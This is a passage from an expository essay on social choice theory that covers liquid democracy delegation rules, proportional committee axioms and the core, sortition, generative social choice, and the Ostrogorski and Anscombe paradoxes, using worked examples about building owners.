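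Amara and Chen now have a joint weight of 2. Suppose Amara, Bruno's first choice, becomes a casting voter and copies Chen's vote. If Bruno's vote goes to her, she and Chen have a joint weight of 3, which violates copy-robustness. So the rule has to send Bruno's vote to Dora, even though he prefers Amara and she is available.

That is strange, but the contradiction comes from a different set of choices, in which only Amara, Chen and Emil vote for themselves. Bruno ranks Amara first and Dora second, while Dora ranks Chen first and Bruno second. The choices are again symmetrical, so by the same reasoning Bruno's vote goes to Amara and Dora's goes to Chen. If Dora then votes for herself, she and Chen must still have a joint weight of 2, so Bruno's vote must go to Amara rather than Dora.

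But the two cases are now identical. In both, everyone except Bruno votes, and he ranks Amara first and Dora second. Copy-robustness requires the rule to send his vote to Dora in one case and to Amara in the other, so no rule can meet all three requirements.

Brill and colleagues had already found a rule for each pair:

| Rule | Confluence | Anonymity | Copy-robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | Yes | Yes | No |
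| Depth-first | No | Yes | Yes, in a narrower form |
| Borda branching | Yes | No | Yes, in a narrower form |

*Borda branching* treats everyone's delegations together and picks the confluent assignment with the lowest total of ranks. In the solar panel vote, two assignments tie with a total of 3. In one, Amara's vote goes to Bruno, who passes both votes to Dora. In the other, Bruno's vote goes to Amara, who passes both votes to Chen. Breaking the tie requires a fixed order of priority among the voters, which violates anonymity.

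The narrower form of copy-robustness covers only people whose votes go directly to a casting voter. Depth-first fails the broader form that Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin use. It sends Amara's vote through Bruno to Dora, who has a weight of 2. If Amara casts her own vote instead, Bruno's vote goes to her, and her and Dora's joint weight is 3. The impossibility doesn't depend on this difference, because in both cases of the proof the person who stops delegating had a direct link to a casting voter.

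A critic could reasonably give up copy-robustness. When Amara decides to vote, Bruno gets the delegate he most wanted, and it's hard to see why he should settle for Dora just to stop Amara and Chen from gaining. The requirement matters more in groups where people coordinate outside the system, because a few well-organised members could collect votes that others would not know how to get.

### Splitting the vote

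The theorem does not cover rules that divide a vote among several casting voters. One of these is the *random walk rule*, which the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer suggested. Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin later showed that it satisfies generalised versions of all three requirements and of guru participation.

The rule models each vote as a random walk through the delegation graph. From each person who delegates, the vote moves to one of that person's choices with a probability proportional to ε raised to the power of the choice's rank, where ε is a small positive number. If ε is 0.1, a vote that reaches Amara has a 91% chance of moving to Bruno and a 9% chance of moving to Chen. From Bruno, it has a 91% chance of returning to Amara and a 9% chance of moving to Dora. It may go back and forth between Amara and Bruno many times, but it eventually reaches Chen or Dora.

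A vote that starts with Amara ends up with Chen with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), which is about 52% when ε is 0.1. As ε shrinks towards 0, this probability approaches one half, and the rule uses that limit as Chen's share of Amara's vote. Chen and Dora therefore each get half of Amara's vote and half of Bruno's, which gives each of them a weight of 2. Utke and Schmidt-Kraepelin proved that the rule always gives the same result as averaging over all the assignments that tie for the lowest total under Borda branching, and they found an efficient way to calculate it.

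The general version of copy-robustness counts both Chen and Dora as Amara's representatives, and their joint weight is 4. If Amara votes for herself, Bruno's vote goes to her, giving her a weight of 2 and leaving Chen and Dora with 1 each. The three weights still total 4, as the axiom requires.

But copying can still give an advantage. If Amara votes the same way as Chen and Dora votes the other way, Chen's side rises from 2 to 3 and Dora's falls from 2 to 1. The axiom allows this because it restricts only the total for all of Amara's representatives. Splitting also means that when Amara delegates and Chen and Dora disagree, the two halves of her vote cancel out, so she has no more effect on the result than if she had abstained.

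Behrens and Swierczek had reached a related impossibility in 2015. They listed seven properties that a system with ranked delegates should have, and proved that no system can have them all:

- *Precedence*: in simple cases, a vote follows the first choice if that person votes, and otherwise the second choice.
- *Anonymity*: voters who behave in the same way are interchangeable.
- *Neutrality*: the rule treats Yes and No alike.
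- *Consistency*: unconnected parts of the delegation graph do not affect each other.
- *Directionality*: delegating to people does not change how their votes are used, unless their own delegations lead back to you.
- *Equality of direct and delegating voters*: in simple cases, copying your delegate's vote by hand leaves the count unchanged.
- *No negative voting weight*: if someone who would have abstained delegates to a person whose vote goes to the winning side, that side doesn't lose as a result.

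The proof goes through 26 cases and ends with a group of 13 people. One of them abstains, and Yes wins 9 to 3. The abstainer then delegates to someone whose vote goes to Yes. This closes a ring of eight people who all delegate, and their backups are so symmetric that Yes and No must get equal support from the ring and the casting voters attached to it. The one remaining voter votes No, so the abstainer's decision to support Yes makes Yes lose.

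Forbidding delegates to pass votes on would not solve the problem. *Readers Asked LiquidFeedback Developers Answer* explains that such a ban would treat direct and delegating voters unequally. Amara's delegation to Bruno would count if he copied Chen's vote by hand, but not if he delegated to Chen.

### Ballots that contradict themselves

Liquid democracy usually lets people choose a different delegate for each issue, as Lanphier suggested. Amara can then follow whoever knows most about each question. But Christoff and Grossi point out that if the questions are logically connected, she can end up with a ballot that contradicts itself.

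Suppose the owners vote on three motions: to repair the roof this year (p), to pay for any repair with a loan (q), and to let the treasurer borrow money (r). Anyone who accepts p and q has to accept r as well, or in symbols, (p ∧ q) → r. Amara delegates the motions to three different neighbours, whose own views are all consistent:

| | Repair this year | Pay with a loan | Let the treasurer borrow |
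|---|---|---|---|
| Bruno | **Yes** | No | No |
| Chen | No | **Yes** | No |
| Dora | Yes | No | **No** |
| Amara's ballot | Yes | Yes | No |

Amara's ballot combines Bruno's answer on the repair, Chen's on the loan and Dora's on borrowing, so she has voted both to repair the roof with borrowed money and not to borrow any. She authorised each vote, but neither she nor any of her delegates agrees with the combination.

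The same thing can happen when the group is ranking options. In *Pairwise Liquid Democracy*, Brill and Talmon (2018) let people delegate each comparison between two options separately, and note that the resulting rankings may not be transitive. Suppose Amara had been on the committee choosing the lift budget, and had asked its first member to compare 0 with 5, its second to compare 5 with 10 and its third to compare 10 with 0. Her ballot would have ranked 0 above 5, 5 above 10 and 10 above 0, which is the same cycle that appeared in the majority vote.

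Majority voting can produce contradictory decisions even when every ballot is consistent. If only Bruno, Chen and Emil voted on the roof, and Emil supported all three motions, the repair and the loan would each pass by two votes to one and the borrowing would fail by the same margin. Making every ballot consistent would not rule this out, but it would at least mean that each ballot expressed a view somebody could hold.

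Amara could prevent the contradiction by checking how her delegates were going to vote and replacing delegates where necessary, but Christoff and Grossi consider this unrealistic. They propose instead that she start with her own opinion on every motion and copy her delegates' votes only if the result is consistent, otherwise keeping her earlier opinions. The drawback, as with their remedy for cycles, is that she must have opinions on questions she wanted to leave to others. She could more simply give all three motions to one delegate with consistent views, but then she could no longer choose the best-informed neighbour for each.

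## Representation as a property of the whole assembly

The fifth account treats representation as a property of the whole assembly, so unlike a delegation rule, it doesn't need to trace each vote to the person who ends up casting it. On this view, Amara is represented on a council even if every candidate she voted for lost, provided that enough members think as she does.

Suppose the owners' building belongs to an estate of 100 households, which elects a council of five. Sixty households are drivers, who want more parking, and 40 are gardeners, who want more green space. Each bloc runs five candidates, and every household approves all five of its own bloc's candidates and no others. If the five candidates with the most approvals win, the drivers take every seat, because each of their candidates gets 60 approvals and each gardener candidate gets 40.

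With n voters and k seats, there is one seat for every n/k voters, a number called the *Hare quota*. Here it is 100/5 = 20. The gardeners fill two quotas, so they have a claim to two seats, and the drivers have a claim to three.

*Selecting Representative Bodies* (Revel, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways an assembly can reflect a population. An assembly is *proportional* to the extent that voting weight within it matches support among the voters, and *diverse* as long as every opinion is present. If half the voters were drivers and half were gardeners, a council of four drivers and one gardener would be diverse but not proportional.

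### Matching each voter with a member

The Chamberlin–Courant rule (1983) and the Monroe rule (1995) both pair voters with individual members of the council. For approval ballots, they work as follows:

- *Chamberlin–Courant*: elect the council that maximises the number of voters who approve of at least one member. Each of those voters has such a member as their representative.
- *Monroe*: assign the same number of voters to each member, or as near to it as the numbers allow. Elect the council, with its assignment, that maximises the number of voters who approve of their own member.

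| Council | Satisfied voters, Chamberlin–Courant | Satisfied voters, Monroe |
|---|---|---|
| 5 drivers | 60 | 60 |
| 4 drivers, 1 gardener | 100 | 80 |
| 3 drivers, 2 gardeners | 100 | 100 |
| 2 drivers, 3 gardeners | 100 | 80 |
| 1 driver, 4 gardeners | 100 | 60 |

The Chamberlin–Courant rule rates the four mixed councils equally, including the one in which a single driver answers to 60 households and four gardeners answer to ten each. Monroe's rule assigns 20 households to each member, so only the proportional council satisfies everyone. The estate could instead keep the lopsided council and give the driver 60 votes and each gardener ten, but the members would then effectively be proxies.

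### Groups that deserve a seat

Few electorates divide into two neat blocs. When approvals overlap, researchers state proportionality as a promise to any group that is large enough and agrees enough. Write Aᵢ for the set of candidates that voter i approves, W for the elected committee, and ℓ for any whole number from 1 to k. The three main promises, as Peters (2021) sets them out in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, are:

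- *Justified representation* (JR): if at least n/k voters all approve some candidate, at least one of those voters approves a member of W.
- *Proportional justified representation* (PJR): if at least ℓ × n/k voters all approve the same ℓ candidates, W contains at least ℓ members whom someone in the group approves.
- *Extended justified representation* (EJR): if at least ℓ × n/k voters all approve the same ℓ candidates, some voter i in the group approves at least ℓ members, so |Aᵢ ∩ W| ≥ ℓ.

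EJR implies PJR, which implies JR. On the estate, every mixed council satisfies JR, but only three drivers and two gardeners satisfy PJR.

An assembly can satisfy PJR but not EJR when some members of a group approve candidates that others in the group don't. Suppose all 40 gardeners approve Rosa and Sami, 20 of them also approve Tess, and the other 20 also approve Ugo. If Tess and Ugo win seats and Rosa and Sami don't, the gardeners have two members between them, which is enough for PJR. But each gardener approves of only one of those members, and EJR requires that at least one gardener approve of two.

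A guarantee to one voter in a group is stronger than it sounds, because it also applies to every subgroup. Some rules also guarantee a minimum average number of approved winners across the group. One is *Proportional Approval Voting* (PAV), which the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed in 1895. If ℓ quotas of voters all approve the same losing candidate, they approve on average at least ℓ − 1 of PAV's winners.

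Proportional approval voting (PAV) gives a council one point for the first member a voter approves, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third and so on, and elects the council with the most points. Suppose 60 voters approve only the drivers, 40 approve only the gardeners, and three drivers and one gardener already have seats. A fourth driver would add 60 × 1/4 = 15 points and a second gardener would add 40 × 1/2 = 20, so the last seat goes to a gardener.

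The *Method of Equal Shares* reaches the same result by giving each household 1/20 of a unit of money. A seat costs one unit, so the drivers can buy three seats and the gardeners two. At each step, the method elects the candidate whose supporters can cover the cost with the lowest maximum payment from any one household. It may run out of affordable candidates before filling every seat. Baychkov (2026), in *Beyond the Limits of Welfarism*, shows that PAV can also produce affordable councils if their size may vary and each member lowers the council's score by n/k points.

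| Rule | JR | PJR | EJR | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting approvals | No | No | No | No |
| Chamberlin–Courant | Yes | No | No | No |
| Phragmén's sequential rule | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Method of Equal Shares | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| PAV | Yes | Yes | Yes | Up to seven seats |
| Harmonic entropy rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Monroe's rule gives each party at least one seat for every full quota of voters it has, when the number of voters is a multiple of the number of seats. Filling seats one at a time by the proportional approval voting (PAV) score is faster than comparing whole councils, but with six or more seats it can fail even justified representation (JR).

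### The core

The *core* drops the requirement that a group agree on particular candidates. A group S *blocks* a committee W if it can propose a set of candidates T such that

|S| ≥ |T| × n/k, and |Aᵢ ∩ T| > |Aᵢ ∩ W| for every i in S.

A group of voters blocks a committee W if there is a set of candidates T such that the group is large enough to deserve |T| seats and every member approves of more people in T than in W. A committee is in the core if no group blocks it.

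For example, suppose there are three groups of 20 households. The first approves a, b and x, the second approves b, c and y, and the third approves a, c and z. If x, y and z win seats, each household approves of one member. This satisfies EJR, because no 40 of these households agree on two candidates. But together the 60 households deserve three seats, and if a, b and c held them, every household would approve of two members. The households therefore block the council.

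For about a decade, the main open problem in this field was whether every election has a committee in the core. *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* (Peters, 2025) proved that it does with up to eight seats or up to 15 candidates. *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (Becker, Greger and Peters, May 2026) proved this for elections with at most seven different ballots. That September, the same three proved the general result in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the voting rule and the proof during a long session with them, and a computer has checked the theorem in the proof language Lean.

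The proof looks for a set of payments that certifies a committee. Each voter has one unit of money, pays some of it to elected candidates they approve, and keeps the rest in reserve. Let q be the quota. The payments must meet three conditions:

- No voter pays any member more than the voter keeps in reserve.
- The supporters of each losing candidate hold less than q in reserve between them.
- No member receives more than q.

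Suppose such payments exist and a group S wants to replace the committee with T. Each voter in S now pays their old payment for every member who stays and their whole reserve for every newcomer they approve. A voter who prefers T gains more approved newcomers than they lose approved members, and each newcomer costs them at least as much as any member who left. Each voter therefore pays at least one unit, and the group pays at least |S|. But each member of T collects at most q, and each newcomer collects less than q, so the group pays less than q × |T| in total. It follows that |S| is less than q × |T|, which makes the group too small to deserve |T| seats.

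In the example with x, y and z, each household approves of one member, so it must keep at least half its money. Together, the 40 supporters of b then hold at least 20, which is a full quota, so no certificate exists.

PAV's winning committees meet the first two conditions if everyone divides their money evenly, but some members may then receive more than the cap allows. The new *harmonic entropy rule* imposes the cap from the start and picks the committee whose payments can be most even, as scored by a particular measure. If a losing candidate's supporters held a full quota in reserve, swapping that candidate in would raise the score. The winning committee already has the highest score, so there is no such candidate and the committee has a certificate.

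Finding the best committee under this rule is computationally hard, but Becker and colleagues also give a fast method for finding a committee in the core. An election may have many core committees, and nobody has settled which to prefer. It is also unknown whether a fast method exists for the strictest version of their result, which allows fractional coalitions and uses the smaller *Droop quota*, n/(k + 1). *Core Up-To-One for Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) proves a slightly weaker guarantee for projects with unequal costs and voters who value them to different degrees.

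### Why proportional rules reward free riders

Suppose five voters elect three members by PAV. Three approve a, b and c, and two approve a, b and d. The winners are a, b and c. If one of the last two voters had claimed to approve only d, the winners would have been a, b and d, all of whom that voter likes. PAV gives more weight to voters who seem to have little representation, so a voter can gain by hiding support for candidates who will win anyway. Electing the candidates with the most approvals removes this incentive, but it isn't proportional.

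Peters proved that no rule avoids this choice. Suppose that there are at least three seats, that the number of voters is a multiple of the number of seats, and that there are more candidates than seats. Then no rule that always selects exactly one committee from approval ballots meets all of these conditions:

- *Weak efficiency*: if voters between them approve enough candidates to fill the committee, nobody without any approvals wins a seat.
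- *Proportionality*: when any two ballots are either identical or have no candidate in common, a candidate who is the only choice of at least n/k voters wins a seat.
- *Strategyproofness*: no voter can, by leaving approved candidates off the ballot, keep every approved member they would otherwise have had and gain another.

These conditions are very weak. The proportionality condition guarantees nothing to parties with two candidates, and the strategyproofness condition covers only one kind of lie. The theorem applies to the estate, which has 100 voters and five seats.

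The core of the proof uses three voters, three seats and four candidates. The voters approve {a, b}, {c} and {d}. Proportionality gives seats to c and d, and since a and b are interchangeable, we can suppose that a takes the third seat.

If the second voter approves a as well as c, the winners must still be a, c and d, or that voter would gain by leaving a off. If the first voter then drops a, proportionality gives seats to b and d. The third seat must go to c, because if it went to a, the first voter would have gained b by dropping a. Five more rounds of the same reasoning lead to the ballots {b}, {c} and {a, d}, with a, b and c as the winners.

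Finally, the first voter approves *a* again, and the winners must stay the same. The third voter approves *a* and *d* but gets only *a*. If the third voter leaves *a* off the ballot, the ballots are the same as the original ones, under which *a*, *c* and *d* won. The third voter therefore gains *d* by lying, which violates strategyproofness.

A computer search found the contradiction, and Peters simplified it into steps a person can check. He extended the result to larger elections by showing that any rule meeting the conditions there could be reduced to a rule for this small case. The result requires the number of voters to be a multiple of the number of seats. This requirement may be unnecessary in general, but the search found rules that meet the conditions for some small electorates that don't satisfy it. If proportionality uses the Droop quota and applies to all ballots, the conflict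 holds for any electorate of at least k² voters. *Strategyproofness and Proportionality in Party-Approval Multiwinner Elections* (2022) proves a similar result for voters who approve whole parties, though it assumes a stronger form of strategyproofness.

Voters who fill in their own ballots may not bother to free-ride, since it takes a good guess about who will win. An advocate with good forecasts would do it routinely. If everyone had such an advocate, much of the agreement that a proportional rule relies on would be missing from the ballots.

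### Drawing the assembly at random

*Sortition* selects members by lot, so nobody votes or has a reason to misreport their preferences on a ballot. It gives each household the same chance of a seat, but a small council is a poor sample. If the estate drew five households at random, it would get three drivers and two gardeners only about 35% of the time. It would get no gardeners about 7% of the time and a gardener majority about 31%. People can also refuse to serve, and those who accept may differ from those who don't.

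Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, uses statistical learning theory to ask how large a sample must be. Each item in the sample pairs a randomly drawn issue with a random person's preference on it, and important issues are more likely to be drawn. The group then chooses a package of decisions on all the issues from a set of allowed packages, 𝒞. In a legislature, the packages might be possible bodies of law, and in language model training, they are the ways the model could behave.

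For yes-or-no issues, let a package's score be the probability that it agrees with a random person on a random issue. Qiu's bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every package's score in the sample is within ε of its score in the population, as long as the number of pairs is at least

(c/ε²) × d × (log d + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)).

Here c is a constant, and d is the *VC dimension* of 𝒞, the largest number of issues on which the allowed packages include every combination of answers. Ten fixed manifestos have a dimension of at most 3, because covering every combination on four issues would take 16 manifestos. If 100 issues can be settled independently, the dimension is 100. The required sample size doesn't depend on the size of the population, but it grows with d, because packages that can be tailored more freely can more easily fit the sample by luck.

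The package that agrees with the most sampled answers therefore scores within 2ε of the best one available. But the package with the best average score may not represent groups in proportion to their size. If the drivers and gardeners disagree about everything, deciding every issue the drivers' way scores 60%, and deciding any issue the gardeners' way lowers the score, so the drivers would win every issue even if the sample were perfect.

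When issues have three or more outcomes, a version of Arrow's theorem applies. Suppose any combination of rankings is allowed. Qiu proves that no procedure based on such samples can meet these conditions for every population, even with a probability of failure that shrinks rapidly as the sample grows:

- *Pareto efficiency*: if everyone prefers x to y on some issue, the procedure doesn't choose a package that ranks y above x when swapping the two would give another allowed package.
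- *Independence*: Arrow's independence condition, applied to the outcomes of each issue.
- *Convergence*: unless people are split exactly evenly between x and y, the group's ranking of the two settles on one answer.

The sample treats people as interchangeable, which already rules out a dictator, so no separate condition against one is needed. More data can therefore remove sampling error, but it can't remove the problem identified by Arrow's impossibility theorem.

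Qiu's stronger theorem covers cases in which the decisions constrain one another. An option x is *privileged* over y if, whenever an allowed package ranks y above x, swapping them gives another allowed package. Suppose a jury must rank acquittal, community service and prison for two burglars, and may not treat the one who stole $5,000 more harshly than the one who stole $50,000. For the smaller theft, swapping two outcomes to put the more lenient one higher is always allowed, but the reverse swap may not be, so the more lenient outcome is privileged over the harsher one but not vice versa.

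Independence and convergence now apply only to pairs of outcomes that are each privileged over the other. The impossibility returns if the privileges on any issue form a cycle of at least three outcomes, as they would if the jury could freely choose an unrelated defendant's sentence. For any pattern of privileges without such cycles, Qiu constructs at least one set of packages that allows a procedure to meet all the conditions. It is an open question whether every set of packages with such a pattern does.

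### Statements as members

An assembly can consist of statements instead of people. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) treats a short list of statements as a committee that represents the opinions of a larger group. The candidates are all the statements anyone could write, which are too many to list on a ballot. Instead, a language model predicts how well a given statement would express a given person's view, and writes new statements for a given set of people.

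The axiom of *balanced justified representation* combines justified representation (JR) with Monroe's equal workloads. It requires that the n people can be assigned to the k chosen statements, with n/k people to each (rounded up or down), so that no group of at least n/k people would all be better off with the same alternative statement. More precisely, there must be no such group and satisfaction level θ for which every member's assigned statement gives them less than θ, while some possible statement would give them all at least θ.

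With 100 people and five statements, the procedure asks the model for the statement that makes its 20th most satisfied reader as satisfied as possible. It assigns that statement to its 20 most satisfied readers, then repeats the process with the people who remain. This leaves no group of 20 with a valid complaint. Suppose there were such a group, whose members would all rate some other statement at least θ but were each assigned one they rate below θ. When the first of them was assigned a statement, all 20 were still available, so the model could have written the statement they wanted. The statement it wrote must therefore have given all 20 of its readers at least θ, including the group member who was supposed to have received less.

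Fish and colleagues tried this on abortion policy. They surveyed 100 US residents, produced five statements, and matched each statement with an equal-sized group from a new sample of 100. Of the new participants, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". None of them had contributed to the list or appointed anyone to it, so the result is good evidence that people can recognise their views in an assembly without having a delegate there. But the study covered one topic with a small sample, and recognising a statement is easier than trusting a representative to vote.

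The proof assumes that the model never makes mistakes. A sequel by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), also called *Generative Social Choice*, proves a guarantee that weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. It also replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length, which makes balance more important. If nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would cover everyone but misrepresent the group. The balanced axiom gives the majority's opinion nine-tenths of the space.

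### Proportional seats and permanent defeat

A council has to settle disagreements that a list of opinions can leave unresolved. If the estate's council votes by majority and each member sides with their bloc, the drivers win every vote three to two, and the gardeners get the same amount of green space as they would with no seats. As Revel and colleagues note, people question whether a body is representative precisely when its decisions seem to go against those it is supposed to represent.

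One reply is that losing votes doesn't show a lack of representation. If all 100 households voted on everything themselves, the gardeners would lose by 60 to 40 every time, and we should expect the same outcome from a council that reflects the estate. Having seats also lets the gardeners question the drivers' plans, and if one driver disagrees with the others about a bicycle shed, the two gardeners can join that driver to form a majority.

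This is a fair defence of the council, but it does little for the gardeners if the drivers always vote together. A better remedy is to apply proportionality to the decisions as well as the seats. Suppose the estate has €100,000 to spend on projects. Under Skowron's guarantee, no set of projects costing €40,000 or less would make every one of the 40 gardeners better off than the chosen projects do by at least the top rating for a single project. The gardeners would then have real influence over the spending, whatever the drivers wanted.

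That remedy works only when a decision can be divided into parts. If the only question is whether to pave over the one lawn, one side has to lose. The estate could still let each side win some of the time by drawing a new council for each such question, since the gardeners would hold a majority about 31% of the time. But the smaller bloc would then sometimes overrule the larger one.

None of this protects a person whose views few others share. If Amara's is the only household that wants a playground, she is 19 households short of the quota for a seat, so even a perfectly proportional council of five need not give her one. A council of 50 would lower the quota to two households, so she would need only one ally to earn a seat, but the playground would still need 26 votes.

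## Do faithful delegates reach the decision their principals would have reached?

Delegates can make a majority lose a vote that it would have won by voting directly, even when every delegate agrees with their principal on nearly everything. A household that nobody agrees with, by contrast, will lose most votes with or without a delegate.

Suppose the five owners are considering a new boiler, solar panels and a bicycle shed. They could vote on each project, or elect one of two parties to decide on all three. Party X would reject every project, and party Y would approve every project. Each owner votes for the party that agrees with them on more projects.

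| | Boiler | Solar panels | Bicycle shed | Party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | Yes | No | No | X |
| Bruno | No | Yes | No | X |
| Chen | No | No | Yes | X |
| Dora | Yes | Yes | Yes | Y |
| Emil | Yes | Yes | Yes | Y |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | X |

X wins by three votes to two, so the owners get none of the projects, although three of the five support each one. This is *Ostrogorski's paradox*. Ostrogorski published a critique of party-based representation in 1902, and Rae and Daudt named the paradox after him in 1976 (Grandi, 2018, *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*).

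Giving each owner a separate delegate doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Amara, Bruno and Chen have delegates who reject everything, while Dora and Emil have delegates who approve everything. Each delegate agrees with their principal on at least two of the three projects, and together they match 12 of the owners' 15 opinions. But when the delegates vote on the projects one at a time, they reject all three.

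In a larger group, delegates can match nearly all of their principals' opinions and still decide every issue against the majority. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2023) extends the table to any number of issues. With 100 issues there are 199 voters, of whom 99 support everything and 100 each support a different single issue. Every issue therefore has 100 supporters, a majority of one. If the single-issue voters have delegates who always vote No, and the others have delegates who always vote Yes, the delegates match 99.5% of their principals' opinions, but all 100 decisions go against the majority.

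These few errors do so much damage because they are all in the same direction and each occurs on an issue decided by a single vote. If a motion leads by m votes, delegates must cast at least m/2 wrong votes to cancel the lead. So we can't infer much about the group's decisions from a high rate of agreement between people and their delegates unless we also know how close the votes are.

### A majority that loses most of the time

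If the owners vote on each project separately, all three pass, and Amara, Bruno and Chen each lose two votes out of three. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described this kind of result in 1976. In *Anscombe's paradox*, most voters are on the losing side of most issues, even though the majority gets its way on every one. If the owners then voted on the whole package, they would reject it by three votes to two.

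This makes it harder to say which decision faithful delegates should reach, because the owners would have approved every project in separate votes but rejected them as a package. Outcome equivalence compares delegates with principals under the same mechanism, so by that standard party X is a poor substitute for three separate votes but a good one for a single vote on the package.

The owners could compromise. Constantinescu and Wattenhofer count a voter as supporting a package if they agree with more than half of it, and as opposing it if they agree with less than half. They proved that with t issues, there is always a package that has at least as many supporters as opponents and departs from the majority's position on at most (t − 1)/2 issues, rounded down. For the owners, that means giving up one project. If they drop the bicycle shed, everyone except Chen agrees with most of the package,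 and it passes by four votes to one.

But the compromise isn't stable, because Chen, Dora and Emil would vote to put the shed back. The full package then loses to having no projects. Amara and Bruno each agree equally often with having no projects and with the boiler and panels, so they abstain, and having no projects loses to the boiler and panels by two votes to one. This is a majority cycle like the lift committee's, but over packages instead of budgets.

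Grandi shows that the two problems have the same logical structure. "Do you support party Y?" becomes a fourth question, with the rule that a voter's answer to it must match their answers on most of the projects. Every owner obeys the rule, but the majority's answers break it. With an odd number of voters, this can't happen if each condition in the rule links at most two answers, because any two majorities share at least one voter, who gave both answers and obeys the rule. Three majorities may have no voter in common, and here no owner belongs to all three of the majorities for the boiler, the panels and party X.

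### Conditions that prevent the paradoxes

Large majorities prevent Anscombe's paradox. Carl Wagner's *rule of three-fourths* (1983) states that the paradox can't occur if the winning side's share of the vote, averaged over all the issues, is at least 75%.

To prove this, suppose more voters lose on most issues than win on most issues. Then fewer than half of the voters win on most issues. Even if those voters won on every issue and everyone else won on half, voters would win on less than 75% of issues on average. For the owners' three projects, the average is only 60%.

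Agreement among the voters also helps. Gilbert Laffond and Jean Lainé showed that Anscombe's paradox can't occur if every pair of voters disagrees on less than about 41% of the issues. Amara and Bruno disagree on two out of three, so this result doesn't cover their case.

Ostrogorski's paradox is harder to exclude, because the majority's position has to withstand every rival package and not just its exact opposite. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, proved that even checking whether some package beats it is computationally hard in general. They give two conditions that are easy to check and that guarantee it is safe:

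- *Large majorities on every issue*: at least 75% of voters are on the winning side of each issue.
- *Single-switch opinions*: the issues can be put in an order, with some of them reworded as their opposites if necessary, so that each voter's Yes answers form an unbroken run from one end of the list.

Opinions might be single-switch if the projects ran from basic repairs to luxuries. Thrifty owners would approve the first few items, and owners who thought the basics could wait would approve the last few. But such patterns are rare. If opinions were random, the chance of finding one would approach zero as the numbers of voters and issues grew. Here, the answers of Amara, Bruno, Chen and Dora alone rule out a single-switch pattern.

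Both conditions still work if some issues matter more than others, provided everyone agrees on the weights. With shared weights, there is also always a package that survives a vote and follows the majority on issues carrying more than half the total weight.

That last guarantee fails when people disagree about how much each issue matters. Suppose Amara and Bruno want the boiler and each give it 90% of their concern. The other three owners oppose it and each give it 55%. Everyone gives the rest of their concern to repainting the stairwell, which they all want. Weighted by concern, the boiler wins by 1.8 to 1.65. But any package that includes it fails, because the three owners who oppose it care more about the boiler than about the stairwell. The owners can pass a package only by going against the weighted majority on the issue that carries 69% of their total concern. Baharav and colleagues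 show that this figure can come as close to 100% as one likes. Wagner's rule still holds if the average also takes account of each person's weights.

### Majorities of majorities

When party X won, the result was no longer a majority decision of the owners, because they had added a stage to the vote. Elected councils also decide in stages, and May's theorem shows what that changes. With two options, only majority rule treats voters alike (*anonymity*), treats the options alike (*neutrality*), and lets any shift in votes towards an option break a tie in its favour and never count against it (*positive responsiveness*).

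The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the numbers of Yes and No votes can matter. If the numbers are equal, reversing every vote leaves them unchanged, so the result must stay the same. Neutrality also requires the result to reverse, so it must be a tie. Any vote with more Yeses than Noes can be reached from a tie by turning some abstentions into Yeses, and positive responsiveness then makes the result Yes. The same argument works for No.

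Voting in districts violates anonymity, because the result can change when two people swap votes. *Equitable Voting Rules* (Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with nine voters in three counties of three. Each county elects a representative by majority, and the representatives then decide by majority. Policy A has five supporters, three in the first county and two in the second, and the other four voters favour B. A wins the first two counties and therefore the decision. If an A supporter in the second county swaps votes with a B supporter in the third, A still leads by five votes to four, but B now wins two counties and the decision.

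The economist Yasusuke Murakami (1966), in *Formal Structure of Majority Decision*, extended the analysis from direct democracy to hierarchies of councils, in which each council decides by majority and passes its decision up to the next, and asked what could replace May's conditions there. He conjectured that a rule for two options must be such a hierarchy if it is neutral, satisfies a strong version of the condition that extra support helps an option, and gives nobody dictatorial power. Fishburn (1971), in *The Theory of Representative Majority Decision*, proved the conjecture as part of an exact characterisation of these systems.

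The same person may hold several seats in such a hierarchy, so the class of hierarchies covers much more than counties. When Emil carries Amara's vote, for example, he in effect has two seats on a council of five. If a group gives up anonymity but keeps the other principles, any rule it adopts is equivalent to some arrangement of representatives. Because the class is so wide, knowing that a rule belongs to it is little help in judging how closely the rule follows the majority.

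### How few votes can win

In the three counties, a policy can win with only four votes out of nine, two in each of two counties. If another tier is added, so that three regions each contain three counties of three voters, a policy can win with eight votes out of 27. It needs two regions, two counties in each region and two voters in each county. Every new tier triples the electorate but only doubles the votes needed. With ten tiers, 1,024 well-placed voters can outvote the other 58,025.

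With n voters, the smallest winning group in such a system has n^(log 2/log 3) members, or about n^0.63. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that no other equal division into tiers lets a smaller group win.

These systems still treat individuals equally in one sense, since nobody has a special role, as a committee chair might. Bartholdi and colleagues call a rule *equitable* if, for any two voters, the electorate can be relabeled so that one takes the other's place without changing the result for any set of votes. Voters 1 and 4 live in different counties, but swapping their entire counties puts each in the other's position.

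Other equitable rules need even fewer votes. Suppose 100 professors belong to ten departments of ten, and each also sits on one of ten university committees, each of which has one member from every department. If a whole department and a whole committee agree, their choice wins, and otherwise the majority decides. Nineteen people can impose a decision, since one person belongs to both groups. For an electorate of any size n, Bartholdi and colleagues found an equitable rule under which about 2√n voters can win. They also proved that no equitable rule lets fewer than √n voters win.

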